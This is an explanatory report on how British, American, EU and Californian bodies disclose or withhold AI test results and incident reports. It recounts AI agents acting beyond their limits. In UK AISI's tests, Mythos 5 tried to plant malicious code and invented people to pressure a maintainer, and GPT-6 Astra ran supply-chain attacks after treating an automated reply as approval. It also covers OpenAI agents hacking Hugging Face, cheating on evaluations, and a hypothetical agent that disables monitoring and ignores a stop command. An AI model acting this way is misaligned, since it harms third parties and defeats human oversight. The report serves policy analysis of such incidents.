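The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) regularly publishes findings about dangerous abilities that developers cannot simply repair, and it continued after the White House halted CAISI's reports in June 2026. Many of the models it tested were American. Like CAISI, UK AISI is a civilian body. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security and is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

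### The 2026 reports

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* later that month. The institute gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, which required it to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. In three of ten attempts, it also finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3.

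In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The institute also estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). The institute's November 2025 estimate of a doubling every eight months implied less than threefold growth in a year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

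UK AISI made the faster estimate internally in February and described it in May, by which time Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the trend. In July, UK AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability, including a gap it had measured internally on models released in 2025. Ordinary checking and writing could explain these delays as easily as a security review could.

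The August report was about a failure in the institute's own testing. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They discovered that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had taken action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions in ten of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

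The institute acknowledged that it had given the agents open internet access without monitoring them closely enough, and that in some runs a faulty prompt had made it appear to them that the task had no permitted solution. It said it was disclosing the incident so that others could learn from it. It also published a 35-page technical report, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.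 The institute warned that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* had given some information about this test three weeks earlier, in early September, shortly after OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The system card was probably Socket's source. If so, OpenAI released results from a government test before the government did.

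### What the Mythos report included and left out

The April report on Mythos Preview gives a good idea of what UK AISI will publish about an American model that was available only to selected users.

| Subject | Disclosed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 73% on expert challenges; an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 | Results for each individual challenge |
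| Number of runs | Ten attempts at The Last Ones and an average of five on the harder challenges, with limits on the text processed | The records of what the model did in each run |
| Task design | Four levels of difficulty, the attack's length and the time a human expert would need; a separate paper has more detail | The challenges themselves and their solutions |
| Weaknesses of the test | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms | An estimate of how the model would perform against a defended network |
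| Preparation of the report | NCSC's general advice to readers | Who reviewed the draft and whether anyone asked for changes |

Reporting the number of runs helps readers avoid taking a rise from 30% to 60% as firm evidence of improvement. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. For six successes, the range is about 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos may well have been better at The Last Ones, but these results alone do not prove it.

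The missing run records matter because models can cheat, and an outsider who sees only a score cannot tell whether the model broke in as intended or found a shortcut in the test. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The institute examines such records itself, but publishing them in full could expose attack techniques and give developers the answers to future tests. It could publish more excerpts with the technical steps removed, as it partly did in August when it described the agents' behaviour.

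### Who approves a British report

UK AISI says on its blog page that it shares "many" of its tools and findings. When it set out its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it expected to publish only a selection of results and to withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also planned to keep details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor models to them.

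The institute has become more open about whose models it tests. When it published its first technical results in May 2024, it identified five models only by colours such as Red and Purple. By 2026, it was naming both the model and the developer, even when the findings were unflattering.

UK AISI still works mainly for the government, and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham received a set of its findings before the public did. They showed that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that Burnham received the findings before he made a statement on AI on Monday 30 November. The institute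 published them the next day. By then, Burnham's office had published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November.

Well before that, UK AISI had consulted NCSC on a series of harder tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that NCSC also helped review the security of the simulated network and published its own post alongside the results. This follows the usual division of work, in which UK AISI measures what models can do and NCSC tells organisations how to protect themselves.

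In his post, Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. UK AISI also disclosed a mistake in the network's router that gave the models a better starting position than intended. These disclosures make the report less alarming but more useful to someone deciding how much to spend on defence.

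UK AISI wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This probably means that the models could do better with more computing power or better tools, since the institute called its results a minimum, but readers could take it to mean that the institute was hiding more worrying results.

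No known published rule on clearance establishes whether NCSC or another security body can block a UK AISI report, how long a draft's review may take, or who settles a disagreement. NCSC could easily raise an objection while helping to design a test, and readers of the final report would then see no sign that anything had been left out.

It is also unclear whether developers can ask for changes, and UK AISI has not explained publicly what its agreements allow. Before publishing the August report, it notified GitHub, where the agents had acted, and other affected parties, and it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Warning people who might be harmed is different from letting Anthropic or OpenAI edit findings about their models.

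Developers have informal power because the agreements are voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. This reliance could tempt UK AISI to soften a report. The August and September reports suggest that it did not soften them much, although outsiders cannot compare them with the drafts.

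On 1 September, within weeks of the incident report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access. No public evidence connects the lack of early access to the report. UK AISI's chief, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the Financial Times linked the decision to growing protectionism.

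The US government can also prevent a British report on a model by keeping UK AISI from testing it. ITPro cites a Politico report that ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models launched on 22 September from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. An unnamed senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it remained unclear whether they included the September models.

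### Requests for UK AISI's records

Because UK AISI is part of DSIT, anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. DSIT normally has 20 working days to reply but can take longer if it needs to weigh the public interest. It must say whether it holds the information and, if so, provide it, but an exemption may release it from either duty or both.

| Exemption | What it covers | Does the public interest count? | A possible AI example |
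|---|---|---|---|
| Section 23 | Information from, or relating to, security bodies listed in the Act, such as MI5 and GCHQ | No | NCSC's comments on a draft |
| Section 24 | Other information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes | A method for testing attacks on government networks |
| Section 27 | Information whose release would harm foreign relations, or which another state supplied in confidence | Yes | Unpublished results from CAISI |
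| Section 43 | Trade secrets, or information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests | Yes | A developer's account of its safety filter |

Where the public interest test applies, DSIT must release the information unless the case for withholding it is stronger. Section 23 has no such test, and DSIT does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. A routine email about the layout of a simulated network could therefore be exempt just because it came from NCSC. A minister can also certify that section 23 applies, and the requester can then challenge the certificate only before a tribunal.

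This means that NCSC's help reduces openness, much as the NSA's help can for CAISI. It affects requests for information more than voluntary publication. NCSC can agree to let UK AISI publish its work, as it evidently did with Zero Energy, but someone who requests earlier drafts may never find out what NCSC had removed.

A developer such as Anthropic is in a weaker position, because DSIT should consider its objections to a disclosure but makes the decision itself. Section 43 applies if disclosure would be likely to harm a commercial interest, as releasing a poor safety score might. DSIT would then have to weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing about the risk. Anthropic would have a stronger case for withholding information it had supplied under a promise of confidentiality, because section 41 exempts information if its release would be a breach of confidence for which someone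 could sue. That exemption has no separate public-interest test, although a court can consider the public interest when deciding whether there was a breach.

To withhold information from a freedom of information request, DSIT must find an exemption that fits it, even if the information carries a British secrecy marking such as Secret. DSIT must also decide on requests for records it holds that another department wrote. It can consult that department, but it cannot hand over both the record and the decision, as a US agency does in a referral.

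Sometimes even the existence of a record is sensitive. If a journalist asked for MI5's contribution to a test of Gemini, a refusal to release it would reveal that MI5 had contributed. DSIT could instead reply that it neither confirms nor denies holding such information. It must give the same reply when it holds none, or people would take the reply as confirmation. Departments may also cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives without saying which one applies, so that their choice doesn't reveal whether a security body was involved. The Upper Tribunal accepted this practice in 2021.

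A requester who disagrees with a refusal can ask DSIT to review it and then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order disclosure. Either side can appeal the commissioner's decision to a tribunal. Complaining to the commissioner is free, so contesting a refusal is easier in Britain than in the United States, where Protect Democracy had to sue.

The commissioner and the tribunals do not appear to have issued a prominent ruling on UK AISI's evaluation records, so it is uncertain how they would treat, for example, a developer's comments on a draft. The comments might include both trade secrets and requests for softer wording, and only the trade secrets would have a strong claim to be withheld under section 43.

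### The Cabinet Office's Clearing House

British departments have often sought central advice on sensitive requests. The best-known channel was the Clearing House, a small team that the government set up when the Act took effect in 2005 and moved to the Cabinet Office in 2015. Departments sent it requests if, for example, somebody had made the same request to several of them or the answer involved national security. The team gave advice and sometimes reviewed draft replies, but the department remained legally responsible for the answer, so the process was closer to what American agencies call consultation than to what they call referral.

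It made sense to have a central team that could spot conflicting replies before departments sent them. If DSIT confirmed that an intelligence agency had tested a model, for example, it would be pointless for the Home Office to refuse to confirm or deny it. But the team could also slow down replies or encourage every department to adopt the most cautious answer.

In 2020, the news website openDemocracy reported that the Clearing House circulated lists of requests, including the names of journalists who had made them. This was troubling because a department should generally answer the same way whoever asks. The Cabinet Office denied that it blocked requests and said the team helped departments apply the law consistently. OpenDemocracy went to a tribunal to obtain documents about the team, and in 2021 the judge criticised a "profound lack of transparency" about its work.

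A House of Commons committee investigated the Cabinet Office's handling of information requests and criticised it in 2022. The government also commissioned a review by Sue Langley, a non-executive director at the Home Office. The Cabinet Office has since reorganised its central work on requests and appears to have stopped using the Clearing House name, but departments can still consult the Cabinet Office. There are no known public figures on how many requests about UK AISI go through the Cabinet Office or how much this affects them, so it is hard to judge whether the reorganisation has made a difference.

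### Joint reports by the British and American institutes

In April 2024, the UK and US institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, agreed to test models together and share findings, access to models and staff. They published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, having tested both models before release. Each institute ran many of its own tests, and they presented the results together.

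UK AISI and CAISI merged their findings more closely in the Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026. They issued most results under both names without specifying who ran each test. They reported that K3 never took full control of the target software in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Readers can therefore hold both institutes responsible for the figures, but they cannot tell whether the two ever disagreed.

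K3 was also an easier subject than the American models of 2024 because it was already on sale, so the assessment did not depend on confidential access that a developer could withdraw. The institutes updated the assessment on 12 August, which suggests that they had to agree on at least one change after publication.

UK AISI and CAISI have not published a procedure for agreeing on a joint text. Each institute presumably has to clear its results with its own government's reviewers before the other can publish them. If the NSA objected to a sentence based on its information, UK AISI could ask the American side to reconsider, but it could not overrule the NSA. CAISI would be in the same position if NCSC objected to a sentence. The joint report would then contain only what both governments accepted, so the more cautious government would decide each disputed passage.

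Either institute can still publish its own results separately. UK AISI needs no American security clearance to report a score from a test it designed and ran itself, although its agreement with the developer may impose conditions. Its solo reports on Mythos and Astra therefore depended less on CAISI than the Kimi K3 assessment did.

American companies also publish some of the institutes' findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI combined them into an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user. This gave the public specific information about an American product, which CAISI's own reports rarely did, but OpenAI chose what to include.

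### Guidance from several countries' cyber agencies

Security agencies often agree more easily on advice than on test results. In November 2023, NCSC, its American counterpart CISA, and agencies from 16 other countries published guidelines for building secure AI systems. In 2026, cyber agencies from several countries issued joint guidance on AI agents. UK AISI noted in August that the agency heads of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, had also jointly called for better basic security.

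Such texts are relatively easy to clear because an agency can support the advice in them without revealing an attack it has seen or how it found out. For example, ASD (2026), the Australian signals intelligence agency, recommends on its own website starting with low-risk uses of AI agents and limiting their permissions. If one partner wants to mention a secret incident, the others can keep the recommendation and drop the example.

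Having many signatories gives the advice authority, but readers cannot judge from the signatures how strong the evidence is. Each agency may have seen its own incidents, or all of them may be relying on one partner's report. NCSC's December post was more persuasive on this point because organisations could read about the test behind it. Haigh advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

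### Why one government needs another's consent

Intelligence partners share information on the understanding that the country that supplied it controls its further release. This rule, often called the control principle, extends the originator's veto across borders. The practical reason to obey it is that a country whose secrets are published will probably share fewer of them.

American law supports the principle, because Executive Order 13526 presumes that unauthorised disclosure of information a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage national security. The same protection can cover information that the United States produces under a confidential arrangement with another government. The United States could therefore classify a British test method even if CAISI's own staff thought it harmless.

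Unclassified drafts are harder for an American agency to withhold. Agencies usually withhold drafts under FOIA's Exemption 5, but in *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the exemption did not cover requests for help that the FBI had sent to foreign governments, because they are not US agencies. If somebody requested the unclassified drafts that CAISI exchanged with UK AISI on Kimi K3, CAISI might need a different exemption. DSIT could withhold the same drafts under section 27 if CAISI had supplied its comments in confidence, though it would have to weigh the public interest.

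British courts have not treated the control principle as absolute. In 2010, the Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. Foreign Secretary David Miliband had argued that publication without American consent would harm intelligence sharing. The judges took that risk seriously, but an American court had already published findings about Mohamed's mistreatment, so there was little confidentiality left to protect.

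Parliament responded to the wider problem with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which prevents courts from ordering disclosure of sensitive intelligence to help someone with another case. The Act did not repeal the public-interest test in section 27, so a tribunal could still order DSIT to release confidential information from CAISI that did not involve a security body. British officials would have a strong reason to resist, because the United States could respond by asking its companies to withhold their next models from UK AISI.

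## Disclosure rules in the EU AI Act and in California's SB 53

Officials in London and Washington mostly decide what to publish about a model one report at a time. Laws in the European Union and California set more of the rules in advance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 both require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to an authority, and both limit what that authority may share. In the EU, developers give most information to a regulator, and residents can then request documents from it. California requires developers to publish more themselves but exempts the incident reports from public records requests.

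### What EU authorities must keep confidential

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to have such risk. The company behind such a model must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose models. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

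Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also send the AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks. They need to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary for assessing or reducing those risks.

Article 78 of the Act governs what happens to all this information. The Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect:

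- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

According to the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, lawmakers wrote the rule so that national and EU authorities would trust one another enough to cooperate. Under EU law, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but a journalist who asks for a record two years later may find that it no longer exists.

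Article 78 protects particular interests, so it does not make a whole incident report secret. An authority could release the date of an accident and the number of people hurt, as long as this did not harm an investigation or another protected interest. The article also leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings.

Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 favours trade secrecy in practice, although it looks balanced because confidentiality must not hinder enforcement. It proposed giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a data protection case decided in February 2025. The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the other side may see. This approach would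 help regulators find out what a developer knows, but it would not give the public a right to that information.

### The duty to consult the originator

The AI Office may also hold information that a national authority collected, for example during an inspection. Under Article 78(3) of the AI Act (European Union, 2024), information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission may not be disclosed "without prior consultation of the originating national competent authority".

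The sentence then adds the deployer (the organisation using the AI system) and a condition, that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and that disclosure would jeopardise security. This condition may limit only the duty to consult the deployer, or it may also limit the duty to consult the authority that supplied the information. If it limits only the duty to consult the deployer, the AI Office would have to consult the Dutch authority before publishing anything that authority had supplied in confidence about a chatbot. If it limits both duties, the AI Office would have to consult the Dutch authority only about systems such as face recognition at a border.

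In either case, the national authority has an interest in the information, and Article 78 requires that it be consulted but does not require its consent.

### Public access to the Commission's documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by the Commission, the European Parliament or the Council. This includes documents the institutions received from others, such as a developer's report to the AI Office. The supplier of a document has some influence over its release, and how much depends on who the supplier is.

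| Supplier | What the Commission must do | Can the supplier stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | Consult it, unless the answer is already clear | No, but it can go to court |
| A member state, for a document that is not classified as sensitive | Seek its agreement, if the state has asked for this | Only by giving reasons that fit the regulation's exceptions |
| A member state, foreign government, international organisation or EU body, for a sensitive document | Obtain its consent | Yes |

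Sensitive documents are those classified Confidential or higher to protect essential interests such as public security and defence. The EU gives the originators of these documents the same veto as the United States does. In *Sweden v Commission* (2007), the Court of Justice rejected member states' claim to a veto over their other documents. A developer cannot classify its own report, so it has only the right to give its opinion.

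The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would harm public security, defence or international relations, even when the public has an interest in seeing it. When the harm would be to a company's commercial interests or an investigation, the Commission must still release the document if there is an overriding public interest. EU courts generally expect the requester to explain why the particular document matters, and do not accept a general appeal to transparency. The Commission must also release any part of a document that no exception covers.

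EU courts let institutions presume that disclosing some kinds of documents, such as the files of certain competition cases, would do harm, and so skip this examination. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that, according to the Commission's internal guidance, it also refuses access to some other kinds of files without individual assessment while a procedure is under way, even though the courts have "not (yet)" approved a presumption for them.

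The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. A requester who disagrees with a refusal can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The European Parliament's *Report on public access to documents*, which covers 2022 to 2024, cites an Ombudsman inquiry that found systemic and significant delays by the Commission, especially in reconsidering refusals.

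A request to a national regulator for a document falls under that country's own law. If the document came from the Commission, the regulator must consult the Commission unless it is clear whether the document should be released. The regulator may instead refer the request to the Commission.

### The dispute over X's risk report

The Commission's habit of presuming that disclosure would cause harm led to a dispute over a risk assessment report that the social network X had submitted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A journalist asked for the report, and the Commission refused, arguing that disclosure could undermine its continuing investigation of X and harm the company, according to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026). The Ombudsman's office opened an inquiry in September 2024.

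X later published the report with redactions. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho still recommended that the Commission examine the report itself and consider releasing passages that X had removed, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. The Commission did not follow her recommendations. On 7 May 2026, she closed the case by confirming her finding of maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. She cannot order disclosure, so the finding did not by itself make the redacted passages public.

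Someone requesting a developer's report from the AI Office could cite Anjinho's view that the Commission must make its own assessment, whatever the company has redacted. But she also reasoned that the rules for platforms' risk reports differ from those for which courts accept presumptions against disclosure. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish their risk reports, with some redactions. The AI Act does not require developers to publish their full model reports, so the Commission would have a better argument for keeping them secret.

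The known requests and complaints about general-purpose AI have concerned the code of practice, not developers' safety reports. In an access-to-documents request under Regulation 1049/2001, a person named Carvalho asked the AI Office which civil society groups had helped draft the code.

In June 2025, the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about conflicts of interest in the drafting of the code, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). After a member of the European Parliament complained, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 into whether the code wrongly excuses some developers from recording their energy use (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). By early December, no Ombudsman finding on access to a developer's incident report or model report was known.

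### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

California relies less on requests, because developers must publish some documents unprompted. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its most extensive requirements apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million.

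A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put this information in a system card, as many developers already did voluntarily.

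Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

This resembles a Vaughn index, but no judge or requester is there to dispute what the developer writes. SB 53 does not require anyone to approve redactions in advance, so a developer can remove a paragraph on national security grounds without consulting a security agency. The retained copy would help the state's Attorney General check later whether the developer had hidden something embarrassing. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs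 AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. How well this works will depend partly on how much detail California requires in the frameworks. Some contributors to the study have since moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI, all of which have an interest in how much detail is required.

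### Incident reports and who may see them

Developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal, which members of the public can use too. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
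- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES can be short. It gives the date of the incident, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

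Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before doing so. They do not have to consult the developer, so the developer has less say over sharing within government than it would over a public release by the European Commission.

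Large developers also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53's sharing rule mentions incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not these summaries, so officials' authority to share the summaries is less clear.

The public cannot obtain these reports through the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes the exemption for incident reports, and SB 53 also exempts internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such limits, and in SB 53 they reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason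 to keep an unrepaired weakness secret, but a weaker one for withholding the date and nature of an accident a year later. The exemption has no time limit, and a journalist has no right under the Public Records Act to even a redacted copy.

Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must be anonymized and aggregated, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

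Few companies exceed both the computing and the revenue thresholds, so Cal OES may find it hard to write a summary that is both anonymous and useful. If it mentioned a fatal accident in March, readers could probably guess the company from the news. Readers given only the number of incidents would not know whether they involved deaths or deceptive models.

### The attack that fell below the threshold

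OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack caused no known deaths or injuries. Deception can meet the threshold without any injury, but only if it is aimed at the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

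The EU rules might have missed the attack for a different reason. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models involved had not been released to the public. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant its test to be isolated. If OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, Article 78 would have kept much of the report confidential.

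On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), his complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also said the company had not given detailed information on dozens of the incidents. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and that every major AI laboratory faced the same challenge.

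The figure of 80 comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. Bonta could include it in a public complaint because he obtained it through an investigation. If OpenAI had sent Cal OES 80 incident reports, the public might have had to wait for an anonymized total.

### Proposed amendments and federal opposition

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI called for an amendment to SB 53 in August 2026. The company wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend wider reporting, including reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety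 plans* (2026).

He released the recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. These changes need new legislation, which lawmakers could propose from 7 December. Neither account mentions opening incident reports to public requests, so the main effect on disclosure might be to give officials more information.

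California had already regulated AI auditors in September, but those laws do not require developers to commission audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Other states have followed SB 53 with their own laws, including New York's RAISE Act, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as building on SB 53.

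In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026.

SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, which a developer may then follow instead of the state's reporting rules. The federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so Cal OES might have less to put in its annual summary if a developer chose this route.

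### One incident reported under both laws

Suppose a large Californian developer sells an AI agent that manages heating in office buildings. The underlying model exceeds both computing thresholds. On 1 March 2027, the developer learns that the agent in a Brussels building ignored a command to stop, disabled the developer's monitoring and kept a faulty boiler running, and that a maintenance worker died.

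The death makes this a serious incident in the EU and, because the developer had lost control of the model, a critical safety incident in California. SB 53's definition does not require the harm to occur in California.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Report due | 11 March, if the developer has signed the code of practice; otherwise without undue delay | 16 March |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, a Belgian authority | Cal OES |
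| Who else may see it | Other authorities that need it to apply the Act | The Governor, the Legislature, appropriate state agencies and the federal government |
| Consultation before a public release | The developer, unless the answer is clear; Belgium for its own documents | None required by SB 53 |
| What the public can expect | A redacted report or a refusal that a requester can contest | An anonymous entry in a later annual summary, probably in 2028 |

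In Brussels, a journalist asks the Commission for the developer's report and the findings of a Belgian inspection. The Commission consults the developer about the report, and the developer objects to releasing two pages on how its monitoring works. The Commission could reasonably withhold those pages as commercially sensitive. It would have less reason to withhold the time of the accident or the fact that the agent ignored a command, unless releasing them would harm an investigation.

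Belgium has asked the Commission not to release the inspection findings without its agreement, because prosecutors are considering charges. That could be a valid reason under the regulation, so the Commission withholds the findings for now. If the Commission also refuses to release any of the developer's report, on the presumption that disclosure would harm its own investigation, the journalist can ask it to reconsider and then complain to the Ombudsman or sue. Judging by the X case, the Ombudsman might support the journalist and the Commission might still refuse.

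In Sacramento, the same journalist asks Cal OES for the developer's report and receives nothing, because the report is exempt from the Public Records Act. Cal OES has also sent a copy to CAISI, after considering the risk to the developer's trade secrets. That copy is a federal record, so the journalist can request it under FOIA. California's exemption would not apply to that request, but CAISI could still withhold the monitoring details as confidential commercial information.

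The developer may reveal something before any of these requests succeeds. If it makes a material change to its framework because of the accident, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It could redact monitoring details, but it would have to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely could. A reader in Belgium might therefore learn from a document published under Californian law why the developer changed its safeguards, while the Commission was still deciding whether to release the report on the death.
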